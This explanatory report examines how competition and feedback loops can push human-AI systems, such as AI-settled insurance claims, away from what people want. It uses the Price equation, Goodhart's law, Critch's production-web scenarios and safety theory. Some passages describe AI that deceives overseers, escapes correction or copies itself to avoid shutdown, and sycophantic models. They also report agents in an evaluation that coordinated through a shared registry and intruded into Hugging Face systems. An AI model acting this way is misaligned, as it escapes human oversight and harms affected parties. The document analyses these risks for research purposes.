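# Coupled human-AI systems under competition: how they can drift, and how the risk compares with autonomous AI

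## What is a coupled human-AI system, and what counts as drift?

A coupled human-AI system consists of people and AI systems whose behaviour depends on each other's past behaviour. Examples include a firm and its AI tools, a video platform and its viewers, and a government office and the software that ranks its applications. People shape the AI by rewarding or correcting its behaviour, and their own habits change as they use it.

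*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) criticises much AI research for treating machines as solitary agents. Researchers who study coupled human-AI systems worry that, as firms, platforms and offices compete for customers, money and influence, the arrangements that survive may be ones that few of the people inside them would have chosen, even if no AI has a hostile goal. The answers to whether this happens, and whether it is more dangerous than AI acting without people, depend partly on how one defines a few terms that biologists, economists and computer scientists use differently.

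### Coupling

The best-studied case is the recommender system, an algorithm that suggests videos, products or routes. Pedreschi and colleagues describe how users' choices produce data, the platform trains the recommender on those data, and the new suggestions influence the users' next choices, which feed the next round of training. This is a feedback loop, which means that the system's output changes its own later input. A person and a pocket calculator are not coupled, because the calculator influences the person but nothing the person does changes how it calculates later.

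Such loops can produce results that nobody built into them. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which software sends police officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers find crime where they patrol, their reports go back into the software, and the software sends even more officers to the same places. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical record. Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that makes the software less likely to send officers back to a district as crimes discovered there enter the data.

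Coupling can therefore be helpful or harmful. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper on natural, artificial and hybrid minds, describes tightly integrated systems in which a human can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the system does. In these systems, the short feedback loop is an advantage because corrections travel quickly. Where human control is weak, the same loop amplifies errors and dependence. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model people and language models as one dynamical system with three variables (human cognition, data quality and model capability), linked by usage, generation and retraining.

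### An invented example: insurers and their claims

Suppose several insurers use AI to settle claims for damage to homes. Human reviewers check a share of the AI's decisions, and each insurer decides how large that share is.

1. A customer reports a burst pipe. The AI reads the claim and decides to pay in full, pay in part or refuse.
2. The insurer passes a share of these decisions to reviewers, who confirm or correct them. The rest go straight to the customer.
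3. Every few months the insurer retrains the AI on past claims. It treats the reviewers' corrections as right answers, and it treats an unreviewed decision as right if the customer did not contest it.
4. Customers respond. Those who got their money quickly tend to renew. Of those who got a wrongful refusal, some complain, some leave, and some never learn that their policy covered the damage.
5. Managers look at costs, complaints and renewals, and set next year's budget for review. That budget fixes the share in step 2.

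The weak points are easy to miss because each step is reasonable. After a year with few corrections, reviewers look unnecessary, but it may only be that they have come to trust the AI and read less carefully. Cutting the review budget also leaves less human judgement in the training data, and customers who say nothing are then counted as satisfied. All of this could happen without the AI having goals of its own.

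### Learning and selection

Two processes can change how this industry handles claims. One is learning, as when an AI changes with retraining, a reviewer grows quicker or more trusting, or a manager finds out what a complaint costs. The other is competitive selection, in which some variants spread and others shrink because of how they perform against rivals. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) distinguish the two in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*. Selection changes the makeup of a population while the properties of its members stay constant, whereas individual experimentation changes the members while the population stays constant.

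An example shows why the line matters. If insurers that review 30 percent of decisions hold half the market and insurers that review 10 percent hold the other half, the average is 20 percent. If customers move until the second group holds three quarters of the market, the average falls to 15 percent, though no insurer has changed its policy. The average also falls to 15 percent if no customer moves but every insurer cuts the share of decisions it reviews by five points. Persuading managers to keep their review policies would have prevented only the second fall.

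The distinction has a close parallel in AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step during training, to the development of a single organism. It compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether organisms survive and reproduce. It uses "selection pressure" for both. This usage is common in the field but causes confusion, so in this report training counts as learning.

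In practice the processes operate together, and the combined adaptation is fast. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares them in a model of a population whose environment has just changed. When behaviour is inherited and fixed, selection can only spread what some members already do, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. Members that learn and pass on what they have learned avoid this limit. An insurer does the same when it retrains its AI and installs the new version in every branch. But when search and learning follow a wrong measure of success, the modelled population converges on the wrong behaviour even as its measured performance keeps rising, and more search makes it converge sooner.

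In that model, selection can eventually correct the mistake because survival depends on real outcomes. The insurers lack this safeguard because their survival depends on premiums and renewals, which are imperfect measures of whether claims were settled fairly.

### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions for selection. Individuals differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal propagation), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and expressly allowed a cultural one. He also did not require scarcity. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

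The wording needs correcting because success itself need not be heritable, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring individuals have. The trait must be inherited, but offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. The timing of reproduction also matters. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day and type B takes two. Individuals of both types leave the same number of offspring, but A's population doubles each day while B's grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each type, there are 1,024 of A and 32 of B after ten days.

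AI models meet the conditions most clearly. Developers train many variants, build new versions on old ones, and retire those that users abandon. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that inheritance does not require biological reproduction. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Lo and Zhao (2026) add in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that a model lineage also replicates through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

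Firms are a harder case because, although they differ and fail at different rates, an insurer's bankruptcy removes a variant without creating a new one. Hodgson and Knudsen call this subset selection and note that it uses up variation and eventually stops. Godfrey-Smith is also inclined to say that culling alone does not amount to evolution by natural selection. For the process to continue, something must be copied with changes. For firms, the usual candidate is the routine, a stable way of doing things that persists as a firm grows and that other firms imitate.

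A unit of selection is whatever people keep, copy or drop, so a work practice can be one in its own right. For example, consultants, software vendors and departing employees can carry the rule "send only claims above a certain sum to a reviewer" from one insurer to the next. Each insurer adapts it a little, and it can spread through the whole industry without any insurer going bankrupt. The unit might also be the model, the firm, or a reviewer together with the AI she has learned to work with.

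The most successful behavior for a single agent can differ from the most successful behavior for its whole line. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine many copies of one AI agent. In 80 percent of generations, only copies that pursue their task reproduce, and in the other 20 percent, only copies that observe a rule of conduct do. A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, but if every copy does so, the line dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. A line grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule, although the average copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The example depends on strong assumptions, especially that every copy faces the same conditions and that unsuccessful copies leave no offspring. But AI agents that run on the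 same weights do share many of their risks.

### Drift

Drift here means that a coupled system's behavior moves away from what the people concerned want on reflection, with each round of change building on the last. Learning and selection can each cause it.

Biologists use "drift" to mean almost the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry illustrates random drift with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A small sample may well contain too many red balls, but not because they are red. On the account that treats drift as a causal process, heritable differences don't affect who reproduces, whereas in selection they do. Suppose a flood bankrupts the insurers in one valley, which happen to have the most reviewers. The industry's average review share falls by accident, and the next flood may raise it again. If the same insurers fail because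 reviewers cost money, the same pressure will push the review share down next year too.

Selection and chance can produce identical statistics. Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of a reindeer herd, which shrinks whether a wolverine catches the slowest animals or an avalanche buries animals at random. Counting the survivors is not enough to identify the cause. Anyone who claims that competition made an industry worse therefore has to show why the losing firms lost.

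A single model's error is different from drift. An AI that misreads a plumber's invoice and refuses a valid claim has made a mistake, and if it misreads a thousand such invoices, it has a bias. The bias becomes drift when one round's error makes the next round's error larger, as happens when uncontested refusals enter the training data as correct answers and the retrained AI refuses more claims of that sort.

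### By whose standard?

Whether a direction is undesired depends on the standard used, and the obvious standards can conflict. A customer who picks the cheapest insurance policy with the fastest payout gets what she wants now. She might have paid more for human review if she had known how often the AI refuses valid claims and had taken time to think. Her welfare is a third standard, since a cheap policy with poor review may still do her more good than an expensive one she would have let lapse.

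People's present wishes are a poor standard for judging drift because, by definition, a system that supplies whatever people currently reward could never drift. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, observe that people often choose what is immediately convenient without weighing the long-term consequences, even for themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes how human approval in training can also favour sycophantic models, which tell users what they want to hear, over models that serve users' long-term prospects. Using welfare as the standard avoids this difficulty, but someone must then decide what is good for people who may object.

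Reflective wishes are the most workable compromise, but they have drawbacks. Researchers can't observe them directly and must infer them from regret, complaints, or what people choose once they know the facts. Meanwhile, using the system may change people's preferences. People also disagree. A lower review share may be drift from the customers' point of view but exactly what the owners want after long thought, so anyone who claims drift has to say whose wishes they mean.

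Alignment, the degree to which a system does what the relevant people want, has the same difficulty. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent can learn to match the rewards of its environment, but they say explicitly that this is alignment only to the extent that the environment rewards proper conduct. For example, an insurer's AI could fit its incentives perfectly and still treat customers badly.

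### AI acting alone

Autonomous AI risk is harm from AI that pursues its own goals or spreads without needing human cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar boundary, classing the "AI race" as an environmental or structural cause of catastrophe and "rogue AIs" as an internal one. In the AI race, competition pushes firms and states to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it. Rogue AIs may pursue flawed objectives to extremes, seek power or deceive their overseers.

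At the insurers, the autonomous version would be a claims AI that disguises its decisions to escape correction, or copies itself to outside servers so that its owner cannot switch it off. In the coupled version, each cycle depends on someone's decision to renew, to approve or to cut a budget. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the harm would continue if people stopped cooperating.

Whether a system is coupled or autonomous can be a matter of degree. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao treat autonomy as the degree to which AI systems can recover from a shared failure without human help. Real incidents can also combine elements of both. Brennan and colleagues recount an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which roughly 1,200 AI agents each received a cybersecurity task in an isolated computing environment. The agents found a software registry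 that all of them could reach, used it as a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion was autonomous in that it was not part of their assigned tasks. But people had set up the test, and the evidence does not establish how the agents acquired the behaviour. It may have come from training that rewarded task performance, in which people chose what to reward.

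## How can competition take a system where nobody in it wants to go?

The reviewed share of insurance claims can fall through selection or through learning. In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits the total change exactly into these two effects. Researchers can use it to calculate how much an industry changes even when no firm in it changes its own practices.

### The Price equation

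Let z be a trait of a firm, such as the share of claims that its staff review. Let w be the factor by which the firm grows in a year, so that w = 1.05 means growth of 5 percent. A bar over a letter, or an E in front of it, means the average over all firms, weighted by their size at the start. The change in the average trait is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance term, Cov(w, z), is selection. It is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The other term, which biologists call transmission, averages the changes in each firm's own trait (Δz), giving more weight to firms that grow. It covers learning, cost-cutting, careless copying and anything else that is not selection.

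Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from definitions alone. After a year, each firm has the trait z + Δz and is weighted by its new size, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ plus E(wΔz)/w̄, where E(wz) − w̄z̄ is by definition the covariance of w and z.

Suppose half the insurance industry, by size, reviews every claim (z = 1) and grows 5 percent a year. The other half reviews none (z = 0) and grows 10 percent, because it is cheaper and pays faster. Because z is either 0 or 1, its average is the share of the industry that reviews claims, a special case that *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out. The average growth factor, E(w), is 1.075, and E(wz) is 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.525. The covariance is 0.525 − 1.075 × 0.5 = −0.0125, and dividing by 1.075 gives −0.0116. The share that reviews claims falls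 from 50 percent to 48.8 percent in one year and to 28 percent after twenty years, though no firm has changed its review policy.

If the reviewing insurers also cut their review from 100 to 98 percent of claims in the first year, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.05 × (−0.02)/1.075 = −0.0098. That year's fall is 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.2.

Managers at the reviewing insurers may not notice that anything is wrong. After twenty years, their firms are 2.65 times their original size and review more claims than ever. Customers may not notice either. They might all prefer an industry in which people check most decisions, but a customer who picks the faster insurer gets a faster payout and has almost no effect on the industry.

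The speed of the change depends on the covariance, which equals the slope of growth against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. In the example, full review lowers growth by five points, and the variance starts at its maximum of 0.25. By the twentieth year, the variance has fallen to 0.20 and the yearly loss to 0.9 points.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any growth rates and doesn't predict them. Gardner recounts a complaint by van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this. The equation defines selection, but forecasting requires a separate explanation of why some firms grow faster. Chance events such as floods can produce a covariance too, so Gardner excludes luck by using the growth expected across all possible outcomes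 instead of the growth that happened.

The equation also requires a definition of growth. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which applies it to institutions, notes that researchers define cultural fitness in conflicting ways. An insurer's success could mean its premiums, its customers or the number of rivals that copy its policy, and one of these can rise while another falls. The paper also separates selection between groups from selection within them. For example, customers might move to the insurers that review most, while managers inside each insurer give more work to the branches that review least. The industry then moves in the direction of the larger of the two covariances.

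### Goodhart's law

Customers, managers and investors can reward only what they can see. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. This can happen through selection on a proxy, a visible stand-in for what people want.

Suppose an insurer's growth increases linearly with some score, but people care about fairness. Selection then raises average fairness only if insurers with higher scores tend to be fairer, that is, if the covariance between score and fairness is positive.

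Suppose an insurer's score is the number of decisions in every hundred that customers don't contest. Insurer A decides 90 of 100 claims fairly, and half of the 10 wronged customers complain, so its score is 95. Insurer B decides 80 fairly, and half of the 20 wronged customers complain, so its score is 90. If only these two compete, the fairer one grows faster. Then insurer C enters, which decides only 70 claims fairly but has a complaint form so long that just 2 of the 30 wronged customers finish it, so its score is 98. If the three are equally large, the covariance between score and fairness is negative, so competition lowers average fairness while raising the average score.

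C's managers need not have designed the form to put anyone off. It is enough that insurers with such forms grow.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) extends this kind of reasoning from market shares to human survival. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, and anyone can end up there. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

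The main illustration is a story called the production web. Software companies sell an AI "management assistant", and managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, robotic manufacturers join them, and in time the web becomes self-sufficient. One of its companies develops an engineering assistant, and within a few years nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

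People benefit at first, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies have stopped using banks, which are too slow for them, so auditors have no paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Lawyers can't show harm to consumers when prices keep falling. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Production eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

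Critch then tells three more versions of the story, and all four end with human extinction. In the second, engineers' jobs go before managers' jobs. In the third, the banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The fourth, much faster version starts with decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and hold digital money. Within about a year they are giving away houses and food, and soon afterwards their factories are building more factories.

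The versions share competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop, a mechanism that brings a system back on course after a disturbance. If banks are slow, companies go around them or the banks speed up, and if one country regulates, production grows in another. An observer can therefore foresee that people will lose control without foreseeing which jobs will go first. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent with its own aims, and the insurers show why no such agent is necessary. If a regulator closes the fastest-growing insurer that reviews nothing, its customers can go to the next one, and the growth gap between the two policies remains.

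Competition can lead to an outcome nobody wants even with a human in the loop. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert officials who have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm ends in catastrophe in both versions because each country answers threats with threats. This is an example of what political scientists call structural risk.

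These are stories, and Critch offers no model or data to show how likely they are. They also assume that a large part of the economy always moves to the most efficient arrangement available.

### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different difficulty in the discussion that followed the essay. He argued that a firm whose AI managers are aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible, then use the proceeds for its shareholders' benefit. It was therefore unclear why the shareholders end up with nothing. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity, and an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed that the systems in the stories were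 simply misaligned with their owners in the usual sense.

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as all or nothing, when it is a matter of degree. If you multiply 0.9999 by itself a million times, the result is practically zero, whereas 1 would stay 1. This comparison fits only if small misalignments compound and nobody corrects them along the way. Critch then described how the correction might stop. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, whose comments keep it on track. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this to keep pace. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

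Christiano considered this a central case of misalignment. In his view, alignment research is meant to prevent both an AI that keeps its owners content from one decision to the next while moving away from what they really want, and an AI that the owners have to check every day to stop it from taking their property. Another participant suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI is nearly aligned and competition explains why boards give up check-ins. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned from the start.

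The two also disagreed about how much human values put a competitor at a disadvantage. Christiano imagined an economy that saves 99 percent of its income and a person who saves only 95 percent and spends the rest on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it has fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is just under a third, which makes Christiano's point stronger. He added that taxes and wars move wealth around much faster than that. The outcome for the insurers depends just as much on how far review slows growth. If full review lowers growth by half a percentage point instead of five, so that reviewing firms grow 9.5 percent a year against 10, the reviewed share is still 47.7 percent after twenty years.

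Critch accepted that supporting humans is a small burden in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a considerable advantage early on. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but one contains a subculture that cares only about efficiency. The subculture makes its host more productive, so the rival culture copies it. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders on either side. Christiano asked why people who care only about power should beat people who care about human flourishing but still invest in gaining influence. Critch answered that groups with simple, shared aims find it easier to cooperate with one another. Christiano objected that the companies in the production web compete for profit, and that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose ground. Critch maintained that such companies could still make deals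 that benefited both sides, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, doubted that governments would stand by, because a handful of great powers control most of the world's AI industry and honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that extinction was coming. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for an alignment newsletter, thought its scenario would stop being plausible if either the coordination failure or the alignment failure became much less severe, and Critch agreed.

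Critch's account of the boards explains well how oversight can disappear when nobody wants it to, but it is less convincing on why owners should lose everything. Competition pushes firms to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine who receives what they produce. For the owners to lose the output as well as oversight, either the AI's objectives must be wrong or the institutions that enforce ownership must fail.

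### How strong is selection among real firms?

The production web depends on lagging firms losing business quickly, but in real industries they often survive for years. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is more than five. The gaps also last. A plant that is 10 percent ahead of its industry this year will typically be 6 to 8 percent ahead next year. Still, in almost every country and period economists have examined, more productive firms are more likely to survive.

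*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) measured the strength of market selection among 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States from 2000 to 2007. Like Price, the paper separated changes inside firms from shifts between them. In the median industry, the movement of workers between firms accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. These figures leave out selection through bankruptcy, because the data did not distinguish firms that closed from firms that stopped appearing in the records.

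They also tested how well productivity predicts a firm's sales growth. In the median industry, it explained between 14 and 19 percent of the variance. Nearly all of that came from recent changes in productivity, and almost none from a lasting lead over rivals. The twenty-year calculation for the insurers instead assumes that firms without reviewers grow faster every year. In the manufacturing data, a 1 percent rise in productivity went with one-time extra sales growth of about 0.2 percent. If insurers followed the same pattern and dropping review made a firm 10 percent more productive, the reviewed share would fall from 50 to 49.5 percent and stay there.

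Other studies suggest that selection may be stronger. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, applies the Price equation to Danish firms and argues that the usual method understates selection when an economy moves from manufacturing to services. Workers then move to industries with lower output per person, which hides the gains of the better firms within each industry. The earlier work Holm reviews mostly finds small effects, but some are large. In American manufacturing between 1977 and 1982, selection accounted for 85 percent of labour productivity growth. Holm also finds tentative signs that selection is stronger in downturns, when weak firms have less revenue to survive on.

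Productivity is an imperfect proxy for what keeps a firm in business. Economists usually measure output by revenue, so a plant that can charge captive customers more looks more productive than it is. Syverson describes work with Foster and Haltiwanger showing that markets select for profitability, and that differences in demand do much to explain which plants survive.

Market power gives firms slack, meaning they can operate in ways that would otherwise lose them business to rivals. Concrete is a good test because it is expensive to transport, so plants compete only with others nearby. Syverson found that where construction is dense and customers can easily switch, the least productive plants are missing. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri also found stronger selection among new American firms in less concentrated industries, although a firm's relative fitness explained only a modest part of which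 firms closed. Slack can protect human review, since an insurer with loyal customers can afford to keep reviewers after its rivals have dismissed theirs, but it can equally protect an insurer that treats its customers badly.

An industry can drift even when selection is weak, because competition also changes firms from the inside. High transport costs long protected American iron ore mines from foreign rivals, and for decades they produced about two tons of ore per worker-hour. Around 1980, Brazilian ore became cheap enough to compete in the Great Lakes region. Schmitz, whose study Syverson summarises, found that the mines responded mainly by loosening strict rules about which worker could do which task. By 1985 output per worker-hour had doubled to four tons, almost entirely through changes within existing mines, which the Price equation classes as transmission. Critch's boards make the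 same kind of change when they give up their meetings with the automated chief executive. This can happen without any company failing, as long as each board fears that its own might.

### Does AI strengthen selection?

Most of the figures on firms predate the spread of generative AI. Dosi and colleagues' data end in 2007 and Holm's in 2010. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to firms made up of people and AI agents. The extended equation has separate terms for selection between groups, among the people in a group, and among its AI agents. It also has terms for cases where people's success correlates with AI agents' performance, or the reverse. Harré supports the framework with case studies but does not estimate whether AI makes selection stronger.

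There are reasons to expect that AI could strengthen the competitive pressure to reduce human oversight. Harré notes that AI agents can adapt within milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and institutions take months or years. The faster the AI works, the more a firm loses by waiting for a human decision, and the more firms with less oversight may outgrow the others. AI could also make successful practices easier to copy. Syverson infers from the lasting gaps between firms that something prevents the laggards from reproducing what the leaders do, but installing software is easier than reproducing a rival's way of working.

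But copying also makes firms more alike, and selection needs variation. If every insurer rents the same claims model and adopts the same review policy, none can gain customers by reviewing more or less than the others, so selection on review stops. An update to the model can also change how the whole industry treats its customers at once. If AI leaves an industry with fewer and larger firms, market power may weaken selection further. Syverson cites a model by Holmes, Levine and Schmitz in which firms with little competition are slower to adopt new technology, because each week of disruption costs them more in lost profit.

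Selection can also remove a harmful arrangement. In one of Harré's cases, Amazon's scheduling software gave workers consecutive shifts with less than eight hours between them. The schedules complied with company policy and improved some measures of efficiency, but absenteeism and safety incidents rose, workers protested, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. The harm to workers had also hurt the company. When an insurance customer never learns that her policy covered the damage, her insurer isn't hurt in this way, so competition gives it no reason to change.

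## How do sociotechnical frameworks explain this kind of drift?

The Price equation puts everything that changes inside a firm into a single term, so it can show that an insurer cut its review from 100 to 98 percent of claims, but not why the managers thought this was safe. Researchers who use sociotechnical frameworks try to explain such decisions by studying people, tools, rules and incentives together. At an insurer, these include the claims AI, the reviewers who read its decisions, the rule about which claims they see, and the bonus a manager earns for cutting costs.

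*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "sociotechnical gap" for the difference between the social outcome designers intend and what their technical methods achieve. Safety researchers were studying how such gaps grow long before anyone used AI to settle claims.

### Work that moves towards the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. People vary what they do from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers keep pushing for lower costs and staff try to save effort, so the point tends to move towards the safety boundary.

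A reviewer with forty files to clear by evening learns which ones she can approve after reading only the AI's summary. Her manager finds that checking a smaller sample brings no extra complaints that quarter, though neither of them has decided to take a risk with customers.

Extra safeguards can hide drift. Suppose a reviewer, the complaints desk and an outside ombudsman each miss 10 percent of the wrongful refusals that reach them. If their misses are independent, one wrongful refusal in 1,000 gets past all three. If each becomes careless and misses 30 percent, 27 in 1,000 get through, so tripling each error rate has raised the customers' risk 27-fold. Rasmussen points out that people in one department can't see how far the others have slipped, and concludes that layered defences tend to degenerate when cost pressure dominates.

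Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had handled passenger numbers, truck loads, berths, schedules and crew working patterns, each trying to save time or money. Rasmussen argues that if someone had prevented the slip that triggered such an accident, another slip would very likely have triggered it later.

Rasmussen is sceptical of wider safety margins, which people tend to use up, and of safety campaigns, which work only for as long as someone keeps them going. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. An insurer could make it visible by showing reviewers and managers the measured rate of wrongful refusals each month, but someone must first decide what rate is unacceptable. Engineers can calculate the safe limits of a power plant, but Rasmussen admits that finding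 such limits for less structured work was still a research problem. His model also describes work within one system of control, so it doesn't cover customers moving from careful insurers to careless ones.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the space shuttle Challenger disaster to explain why experienced people accept a risk that would once have alarmed them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the booster manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber O-ring seals. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

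The managers' actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules", Vaughan told Times Higher Education, although she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them. Engineers could examine the seals only after a flight. They repaired what they found, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book. NASA judged damage each time against what it had accepted the time before, so the standard moved without anyone noticing. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, adds that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation and that people explained away unwelcome test results.

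Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 2 percent of valid claims and investigates only if the rate rises by more than 0.5 percentage points in a year. The rate could rise by 0.4 points every year and reach 6 percent after ten years without triggering an investigation. A fixed limit of 3 percent would have triggered one in the third year. The drawback is that new evidence sometimes justifies changing a standard, so managers need a way to tell such evidence from habit.

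Columbia Magazine traces this kind of drift to a mix of production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. An insurer without rivals could have all three, so removing competition would not necessarily stop the drift.

### Tight coupling and decaying control

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled one, steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene, so a small failure can become a disaster. Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity.

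If an insurer's refusals don't take effect until Monday, a reviewer can still catch a mistake. The process is more tightly coupled if a refusal immediately cancels the repair and enters the training data for the next model. Perrow's approach suggests restoring the delay. However, he had no reliable way to measure coupling or complexity, and classified industries by his own judgement.

Coupling can also tighten as a side effect of efficiency. *Going Solid*, a 2005 paper on patient safety, uses Rasmussen's model to describe how the condition of each hospital unit comes to depend on the conditions of all the others when the hospital fills up. A reviewer's spare hour, like an empty bed, leaves room for an unexpected case.

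The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. People at each level, from the regulator down to the claims desk, set limits for the level below and need accurate reports back from it. Accidents happen when the limits aren't enforced, which can occur even if every component works as designed. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) starts from the hypothesis that researchers can model, analyse and engineer an organisation's safety culture. Its method, system dynamics, simulates the feedback loops through which a safety programme can weaken.

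Control often decays because the people in charge have an outdated picture of what they control. As Rasmussen put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An insurer's board, for example, may know that reviewers check 30 percent of decisions but not that they now spend two minutes on each file instead of twenty. A regulator who counts complaints won't hear from customers who don't know that their policy covered the damage.

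To find weak points, Rasmussen would ask whether each decision-maker knows the objectives and limits, receives accurate information, can act on it, and is committed to doing so. The control approach works best when people agree on what the limits should be. If an insurer's owners are content with a high rate of wrongful refusals, its controls can work perfectly and still leave customers worse off.

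### Pressures beyond the firm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, include a firm's competitors in the system they analyse. They argue that people who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. They call a risk structural if it would stay about the same after one person changed their behaviour.

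One example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

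AI can also change the pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how it might help states track missile submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system had malfunctioned. The insurers could face a similar change on a smaller scale. Once customers are used to getting paid within a minute, an insurer that takes three days to review a claim loses people who would previously have waited.

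Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour remedying this through collective action, such as a minimum review share for every insurer. For this to work, people must agree on the problem and on where to set the limit, and they need ways to monitor compliance and punish violations.

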